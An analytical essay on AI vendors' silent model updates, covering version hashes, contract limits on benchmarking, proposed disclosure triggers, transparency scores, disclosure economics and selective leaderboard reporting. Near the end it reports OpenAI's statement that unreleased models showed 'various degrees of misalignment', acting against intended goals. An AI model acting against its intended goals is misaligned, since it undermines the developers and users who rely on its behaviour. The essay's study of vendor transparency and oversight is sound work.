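Replicate, which runs models for customers, publishes a new version whenever a model's author retrains the model, fixes a bug or updates other software the model needs. Customers can keep using old versions. Each version has its own content hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's exact contents. If anyone alters even one character of the file, the hash changes. A tester who sees the same hash in March and September can conclude that the files are the same, as long as Replicate reports the hash honestly.

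Abraham and Bucknall argue that this shows vendors could identify their models much more precisely if they chose to. That seems right, but hashes of model files would not have revealed most of the changes in the known cases.

Suppose Marlow, the invented vendor, publishes a hash of Marlow 4's weights in its system card. The hash stays the same if Marlow's router sends a question to Marlow 4 Mini instead, if a classifier blocks the question before it reaches the model, or if Marlow adds a line to the system prompt, because none of these changes Marlow 4's weights.

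Marlow could fix part of this by attaching to every answer a hash of the model that wrote it, along with hashes of its prompts and classifiers. But a hash wouldn't show whether the change was a corrected typo or a missing safeguard, so customers would know that something had changed but not whether it mattered. They would also have to trust Marlow, because nobody can calculate a closed model's hash without its files. Replicate's hashes would fail the strict standard for the same reason. Still, giving a false hash would be lying, which is much harder to excuse than using a vague label.

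Replicate doesn't offer this stability for its "official" models, which it maintains itself. In *official models*, Replicate promises to keep the format of their inputs and outputs the same, but also to keep them up to date with the latest version. A customer's software will therefore keep working, although the answers may change.

### Contracts that restrict testing

Outsiders could fill in some of this missing information with the statistical tests described earlier, but contracts may discourage this testing. According to Abraham and Bucknall, six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking in their terms of service. Cohere has one of the best scores for publishing information, but it also has the most explicit ban, forbidding use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes".

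Only one of the six developers bans benchmarking outright. The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) restrict using their services to develop competing products, and a company could interpret this to cover some tests.

Abraham and Bucknall argue that the risk is real, citing Anthropic's decision in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause. Press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. But OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university. Academics have published many tests of these companies' models. The more likely harm is that cautious researchers or university lawyers will decide that a test isn't worth the risk of losing access.

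Some hosts have similar rules. Together AI bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking", even though it discloses more than other hosts about how it runs its models. A customer can read that Together AI runs a model in a 4-bit format, but might break the contract by measuring how much worse this makes the answers.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the vendor within a set period. They should be able to give that notice after the test, because a vendor told beforehand could treat the tester's account differently.

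### Three triggers for disclosure

The study also proposes replacing vague legal terms such as "substantial modification" with three kinds of change, each of which would create a different duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Scores on a set of benchmarks move beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly, or a new dangerous capability appears | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
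| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift beyond a threshold | Update the model's documentation |
| Component | The vendor changes a system prompt, classifier, router, tool, reasoning limit or similar part | Record the change in a log within a set time |

Abraham and Bucknall stress that their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, but the choice of threshold would matter. In April 2026 Anthropic told Claude Code to keep its answers short, and one test score fell by 3%. If that test had been part of the official set, a 2% threshold would have required a full safety evaluation, but a 5% threshold would not. Anthropic would have had to log the new instruction under either threshold, because the component trigger doesn't depend on test scores.

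The component trigger is the most useful of the three because it would cover most of the deliberate changes in the known cases, including ChatGPT's safety routing and Fable 5's hidden limit. The drift trigger could have helped with GPT-4o's flattering update, since broadly comparing answers from before and after the update might have shown the change in tone.

Such a log would be too long to read every day, but customers could look up what had changed when something went wrong. Nobody at Anthropic connected the jump in complaints about Claude on August 29, 2025 with a change the company made to its servers that day, but a customer with access to a public log might have.

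The triggers would help less with accidents, because a vendor can't log an error it doesn't know about and a drift test would probably miss a rare one. Vendors might also tune their models to do well on the official prompts while their other behaviour gets worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the prompts regularly or letting approved outsiders keep some of them secret, but don't expect this to solve the problem entirely.

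### How reliable are the scores?

The exact ranking deserves little weight. Only one person scored the developers, and the second author's later check was not an independent scoring. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), two people scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions and agreed 89.4% of the time. At that rate, two people scoring the 29 questions would disagree on about three per developer. Only three points separate OpenAI, Cohere and Anthropic, so another scorer could easily have put them in a different order.

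OpenAI ranks first by points, but Cohere ranks first by percentage (62.9% against 62.2%) because two questions about chatbots didn't apply to it. Meta's last place is uncertain. Its API was partly closed to new users during the study, so Abraham and Bucknall couldn't check some of the answers. They recorded these as unknown but still calculated Meta's percentage out of the full 37 points.

The points don't always reflect what matters most, either. A developer can earn up to three points for giving long notice before retiring a model, but only one for letting outsiders connect the model to its safety tests. The host scores have a similar problem. Six of the seven hosts got three points out of four, although only Together AI discloses precision and only Replicate uses content hashes.

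The main findings are more reliable than the ranking. When every developer scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages and technical references for a counterexample. They are careless about whether three or four developers describe changes in behaviour, but either number is less than half of the developers.

The biggest limitation is that the rubric measures vendors' documents rather than their conduct, as Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge. None of the 29 questions covers whether a vendor has made an undisclosed change, so Fable 5's hidden limit would not in itself have lowered Anthropic's score. A developer with poor release notes may have changed its models very little. The study shows that outsiders would often have no good way to find out about a silent update, but despite its title, it doesn't document any particular one.

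### A better result on an easier question

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a more favourable picture of release notes. All 13 companies got the point for publishing a change log, and they earned 69% of the available points for information about releases. That is one of the highest averages in the Index, which also covers subjects such as training data, energy use and effects on society. Abraham and Bucknall's results are worse because the two researchers also looked at what the logs contained, while the Index checks only whether a log exists.

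Abraham and Bucknall say the Index found disclosure after release to be among the weakest areas. That is true of how people use the models (25%) and the effects of that use (29%), but not of change logs.

The Index found that Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI had no public rules for how they number and retire model versions. In 2024, Amazon promised to notify customers about new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. But in 2025 it told the Index's researchers that it didn't publish its versioning rules for its newer Nova models, although Bedrock still showed each model's lifecycle stage.

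Eight developers appear in both studies.

| Developer | Silent updates study, out of 37 | Transparency Index, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 20 | 46 |
| Google | 18 | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 32 |
| Mistral | 15 | 18 |
| xAI | 15 | 14 |
| AI21 | 12 (out of 35) | 66 |
| Meta | 8 | 31 |

AI21 has by far the highest Index score of the eight companies, but the second-lowest score in the silent updates study. It disclosed a lot about how it acquired its training data, which doesn't help customers find out whether a model has changed. A company's general reputation for openness is a poor guide to how well it documents changes. The scores are about a year apart, and the Index assessed models current in May 2025, so some of the differences may reflect real changes in the companies' practices.

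The Index also partly measures how willing companies are to help researchers. The seven companies that prepared their own reports scored, on average, about twice as high as the six whose reports the researchers compiled. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Cohere, which came second in the silent updates study, was among those that declined, so the Index has no score for it.

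## Why vendors stay silent, and why they present progress as steady

Vendors are fairly willing to explain why they changed a model. OpenAI diverted some GPT-5.3-Codex requests because it couldn't rule out that the model was dangerous, and Anthropic switched off Fable 5 because a government ordered it to. Altman restored GPT-4.5 only on the most expensive plan because of the model's cost, and Google restricted Gemini 2.5 because it was short of capacity. OpenAI removed ChatGPT's older models partly to get rid of a menu that many people never used.

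These reasons explain why vendors act, but not why they stay silent. A vendor that is short of chips can say so, as Google did. Anthropic gave separate reasons for limiting Fable 5 on AI development work and for hiding that limit. It said the limit "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms", as quoted by Goldman, and that a visible limit would have taken longer to get right. Someone can accept the first reason and reject the second, as Anthropic itself soon did when it kept the limit but stopped hiding it.

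### A 2023 plan for pulling models back

*Deployment corrections* (2023), by O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out what a developer should do when a model proves dangerous after release. Much of the plan comes from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for break-ins. The plan covers only models whose vendor controls access, and it offers five kinds of response.

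| Response | What the vendor can do | A similar known case |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block certain people, or admit only approved ones | Mythos 5 returned first to a set of US organisations |
| Limit frequency | Cap prompts per hour, users or applications | Anthropic capped Claude usage at peak hours, though demand was the likely reason |
| Restrict capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can handle, try to remove a dangerous skill | Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity classifiers |
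| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut access to other software | Fable 5's limit on AI development work |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, power it off, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |

A vendor can combine these. In one invented scenario, journalists discover that agents built on a company's model are trying to destabilise a small country. The company lowers the hourly prompt limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, and tells customers by email.

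The vendor informs its customers in all three of the paper's scenarios, and none of the listed responses involves deliberately giving people worse answers under the same name. O'Brien and colleagues want vendors to contact safety-critical customers first, such as the makers of mental health apps. They are less clear about timing, because they put customer notices under the emergency response in one place and under the follow-up in another.

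The paper also explains why vendors might not act at all. Withdrawing a model breaks the products that customers have built on it, which hurts the vendor's reputation. The vendor loses revenue during the outage and may lose customers for good. It may also face legal claims if its contracts don't clearly allow the withdrawal. A careful company may lose business to a careless one, and withdrawing the model may achieve little if open models soon match it.

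O'Brien and colleagues expected these pressures to grow as more people came to depend on each model. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta took down its science model Galactica after three days in 2022, before many people had built anything on either. GPT-4o is only one case, but it fits the prediction well. It had been ChatGPT's default for more than a year when OpenAI removed it, and OpenAI restored it within days despite its known problems with vulnerable users.

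Shah (2026), in *Ship It, Then Apologize*, argues almost the opposite, that vendors release models too early because withdrawing them later does the companies little harm. In Shah's account, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI recover, but their customers have to rebuild their products. Shah infers this motive from public failures, without evidence from inside any company. Shah also dates one of those failures, the rollback of GPT-4o's flattering update, to 2026 instead of 2025. If Shah is right about the harm, vendors have less to fear from a withdrawal than O'Brien and colleagues thought, and so less reason to avoid or disguise one. Neither work measures how much a withdrawal harms a vendor.

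The disincentives described in the 2023 paper mostly apply to measures that customers can see. A small hidden limit breaks nobody's software and sends few customers to a rival, so a vendor that feared a backlash would have some reason to prefer many quiet restrictions to one open recall, even if the recall were safer.

### What an explanation can cost

The best reason for silence is that an explanation can help attackers. O'Brien and colleagues note that security teams sometimes avoid alerting an intruder they have caught, to learn who the intruder is and what the intruder wants. But the risk of helping attackers justifies withholding only information they could use, and usually only for a time.

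Explanations can also become evidence in court. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement, it was already facing lawsuits over the model, and it did not mention its officials' private safety concerns. A cautious lawyer might well have advised leaving them out, but there is no public evidence that one did.

The evidence about investors is thin. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to list on the stock market. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, The Information reported that some Anthropic investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to talk less about AI's dangers. Another investor told Axios that the company's warnings were credible. The Information's report is evidence of pressure over what Amodei says about AI in general, but it doesn't show that anyone asked Anthropic to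 hide a change to a model. A stock-market listing also creates pressure to disclose, because shareholders can sue a company that conceals important bad news.

Rivals might copy a safeguard that a vendor describes in detail, or advertise to customers whose model has just become worse. These risks are real, but they don't always prevent disclosure, since OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed technical post-mortems.

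Vendors sometimes explain a problem late because they don't yet know what happened. This is the best-documented reason for delay, since Anthropic took weeks to trace several of its faults. A vendor that speaks too early may have to correct itself, as Anthropic did in September 2025 after declaring two bugs resolved. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent company is waiting for better information or hiding what it has.

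Vendors also stay silent about changes they expect to have little effect. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it expected the effect to be subtle. This may be the most common reason for silence because vendors make so many small changes, but nobody has counted how often it applies.

### Why silence shouldn't work

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published an argument that sellers can't gain by hiding the quality of what they sell. Suppose Marlow, the invented vendor from earlier sections, updates its model. The new version's quality is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Marlow knows the number and can prove it at no cost by publishing a test result.

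If Marlow never published its test results, customers would assume average quality, 0.5. Marlow would then gain by publishing any result above 0.5. Customers would realise this and take silence to mean a score below 0.5, which would be 0.25 on average. That would give Marlow a reason to publish anything above 0.25, so customers would lower their guess again. This process, which economists call unravelling, stops only when customers take silence to mean the worst possible result. As *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) explains, concealment is unprofitable when buyers assume the worst.

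If customers assumed the worst about every unexplained change to a model, AI vendors would quickly reassure them, and there would be little need for disclosure laws.

### A vendor that might not know

Dye (1985) proposed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* that managers often keep quiet even about information that wouldn't affect the company's future earnings if it came out, such as a forecast of this year's profit, because outsiders can't tell whether they have it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives a simple version in which a seller's test is occasionally inconclusive. A seller whose product fails the test can stay silent and pass for one whose test was inconclusive.

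Suppose Marlow tests only half of its updates and can't prove that it hasn't tested the others. Of 1,000 updates, 500 are untested, with an average quality of 0.5. Marlow has results for the other 500, and hides any below 0.414. That is 207 results, with an average of 0.207. The average quality of all 707 updates about which Marlow says nothing is therefore

(500 × 0.5 + 207 × 0.207) / 707 = 0.414

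Customers who understand this value a silent update at 0.414. Marlow therefore gains by hiding a result of 0.40 and by publishing one of 0.43, so it has no reason to move its threshold. Hiding poor results works because the silent updates also include untested ones, most of which are better than the hidden ones and so raise the average for silent updates.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, give a general equation for the threshold. If q is the chance that the vendor has no result, and t is the quality below which it stays silent, the equation for Marlow becomes

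q(0.5 − t) = (1 − q)t² / 2

The solution is t = √q / (1 + √q). When Marlow tests 90% of its updates, q is 0.1 and the threshold falls to 0.24.

| Updates Marlow tests | It hides results below | Updates with a hidden result | Share of silent updates with a hidden result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

Better testing makes Marlow publish more of its results, but it also gives Marlow more bad results to hide. When it goes from testing half its updates to 90%, the share of updates with a hidden result barely changes. But while Marlow's silence at 50% usually means it has nothing to report, about two-thirds of its silences at 90% conceal a bad result. Anthropic promised in 2025 to run quality tests continuously on the servers customers use. If it has kept that promise, customers have more reason to be suspicious when it says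 nothing.

Dye's argument also fits the timing of the post-mortems, which all followed public complaints. Once thousands of people have reported a fault, a vendor can't plausibly claim to be unaware of it. But a vendor that first learned of the fault from those complaints would publish at the same point, so the timing doesn't show whether a vendor knew earlier.

The example so far assumes that Marlow loses nothing by publishing. In practice, publishing might expose it to lawsuits, regulators and rivals, which Bertomeu and colleagues count as costs of disclosure. Suppose these costs equal 0.1 on the quality scale. Marlow would then hide results below 0.2 even if it tested every update. If it tested half of them, its threshold would rise from 0.41 to 0.52, so it would hide even some slightly above-average results.

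### What Dye's model leaves out

The biggest difference between AI vendors and the managers Dye describes is that a vendor's customers may not know there is anything to ask about, which makes silence safer for the vendor. Investors know that a company has annual earnings, so they notice when it doesn't forecast them. But a customer who doesn't know that Marlow has changed its model can't conclude anything from Marlow's silence.

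*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) points out that unravelling fails when a sender can't prove that it has no evidence. Similarly, an honest AI vendor can't easily prove that it hasn't changed its model, so it gets little credit for stability.

The theory also assumes that buyers are suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experiment in which one person could reveal information to another or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and tended to withhold bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback, since nobody tells them afterwards which answers came from a weakened model.

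In Dye's model, the vendor either proves the whole truth or says nothing, but real vendors can also be vague. For example, OpenAI mentioned only "usage patterns" in its post-mortem on an update that made its model flatter users.

Vendors also have several audiences. *From Design to Disclosure* notes that the classic argument assumes every seller wants to push the buyer's beliefs in the same direction. But an AI company wants customers to think its model is powerful and regulators to think it isn't dangerous. A result that pleases one group may alarm the other, so it's unclear which results the company would want to hide.

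If publishing always cost the same, vendors would publish only good news, but they sometimes publish bad news too. Bertomeu and colleagues explain this by letting the cost vary in ways outsiders can't see. In a sample of managers' earnings forecasts, they found many that disappointed investors, which a fixed cost can't explain. A varying cost also seems to describe AI companies better, since explaining a server bug may cost almost nothing while explaining a model's role in a suicide could cost a great deal, though nobody has fitted Bertomeu and colleagues' model to AI vendors.

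Vendors may also stay silent because their information is old. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), sellers pay to certify recent observations but stay silent when their observations are old enough. A vendor's test results are most recent at launch, which could be one innocent reason why release notes cover launches in much more detail than what happens later.

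### Steady progress as a message

A broader suspicion is that vendors hold back sudden jumps and hide setbacks so that each model looks like a modest step beyond the last. Some of their public statements favour gradual change. OpenAI has for years defended "iterative deployment", releasing increasingly capable models one after another so that people can get used to each one. More recently, according to Axios, the leading companies settled on the mild word "pacing" and signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing means giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes.

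These statements concern how quickly companies should release models, not how quickly the models have improved. Careful pacing can make progress look steadier to the public than it was inside the company, but a company that announces this policy isn't deceiving anyone. Anthropic at first judged models of the Mythos class too dangerous for general release, then launched Fable 5 once it trusted its safeguards. The public got the improvement late, but knew that a stronger model existed.

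Anthropic's plans to go public often lead people to suspect a financial motive. Goldman reports that Fable 5 came out just over a week after the company confidentially filed for a listing, but any link between the two events is a guess. The timing also fits the smoothing theory poorly, since a company that wanted to look steady to investors would be unlikely to release its biggest public advance that week.

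### Twenty-seven private versions

The best evidence that vendors choose which results the public sees comes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies could test several unreleased versions there and publish only the score of the one they chose. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta, which was about to launch Llama 4, and 10 from Google, but none from academic labs. The paper discloses that many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

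Choosing the best of many versions can raise a score through luck alone. To show this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company that can choose to publish the higher score benefits from that noise.

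Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report their simulation's result inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates a benefit of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrive. Arena is probably right that luck fades with enough new votes, but the press may already have reported the launch-day ranking by then.

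Arena also argues that helping companies find their best version is good. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, the scores differed by 38 points. If the higher-scoring version really was better, releasing it was good judgement. Willison thinks Arena's first reply missed the main issue, which is that the unpublished scores would have shown how well each company was doing.

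Reporting only the best version's score inflates results but does not make progress look steady. If it adds 30 points to both the old model's score and the new one's, the gap between them stays the same. If a company tests more versions of the new model than of the old one, the latest improvement looks larger than it was. Selective reporting does hide versions that scored worse than their predecessors, so the published record is too flattering, but it can be as uneven as the actual progress.

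The study's other well-known finding is that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in Arena's comparisons, while Arena's official list of retired models contained only 47. These removals affected 89% of fully open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. Arena's organisers made the removals, often without telling the vendors, so the removals don't show whether vendors hide their own changes.

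Arena has since tightened its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model tested anonymously before release now gets a preliminary score until enough new votes come in, and Arena publicly lists every model retired from comparisons. Companies can still test several versions privately.

### Launch scores and later limits

Capability charts can record a limit that a model has at launch. When evaluators tested Fable 5, its safeguards blocked some harmless benchmark questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable 5 alone and a "practical" one that included refusals and answers from the fallback model, Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) published a practical score of 64.9, about five points ahead of any other company's best model, and named the fallback model beside the score. About 8% of the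 tasks went to Opus 4.8.

Charts are much worse at showing limits added after launch. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before its June 9 launch, so the score can't reflect the stricter classifier Anthropic added on July 1. A line that plots launch scores against release dates never falls when a vendor restricts a model.

Arena keeps collecting votes after launch, which helps a little, but its score combines old votes with new ones. Suppose a model wins 60% of its first 9,000 comparisons, then the vendor weakens it and it wins only half of the next 1,000. Its overall win rate is still 59%. Arena removes a model it tested in early access if the public version turns out to differ, but its published rules don't require a new evaluation when a vendor changes a model later. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models and changes of method, while a separate page on GitHub lists removals.

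Some trackers test models repeatedly. AI Stupid Level's *claude-fable-5 Benchmark & Live Performance Score (2026)* (2026) describes a score based on fresh runs of coding, reasoning and software-tool tests, meant to show the model's current behavior. Launch scores are still more common because they are cheaper and readers want to know about new models, so the people who make the charts are largely responsible for what the charts leave out.

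Anthropic's pages include some of what the charts leave out. The company added notices about the suspension and the return to its launch page for Fable 5. It also disclosed, in the change log of its revised system card, that an earlier version described a different safeguard for AI development work. Anthropic could have replaced both pages without comment, so it does not seem determined to hide every setback.

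### Public pauses and advertised leaps

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is the strongest evidence against the smoothing theory. In August it told Axios that it would delay Astra, its next model, because the model might have reached "critical", the highest danger level in the company's safety framework. It then announced that it was pausing some of its work. Altman told another journalist that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes acted against their intended goals. Axios suggested that OpenAI might be the first leading company to publicly slow a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

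In September OpenAI announced that it had chosen not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes its explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI was preparing to sell shares when it made both announcements, so fear of investors' reactions evidently didn't stop it from making them.

These pauses are weaker evidence about deployed models. No customer depended on Astra, so OpenAI could delay it without breaking anyone's software. A pause can also work as an advertisement, because a model described as too dangerous to release sounds impressive. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom thought OpenAI's effort was sincere, but added that more of its researchers would otherwise have left. He was judging OpenAI's motives from outside, and the company could have been sincere and also wanted to keep its researchers.

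Vendors also advertise sudden improvements. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's abilities "exceed those of any model we've ever made generally available". Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research and labs, told Fortune that it scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 and other leading models. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called it a "step change". Companies that wanted progress to look gradual would not talk like this, so vendors seem happy for it to look sudden when the change is an improvement.
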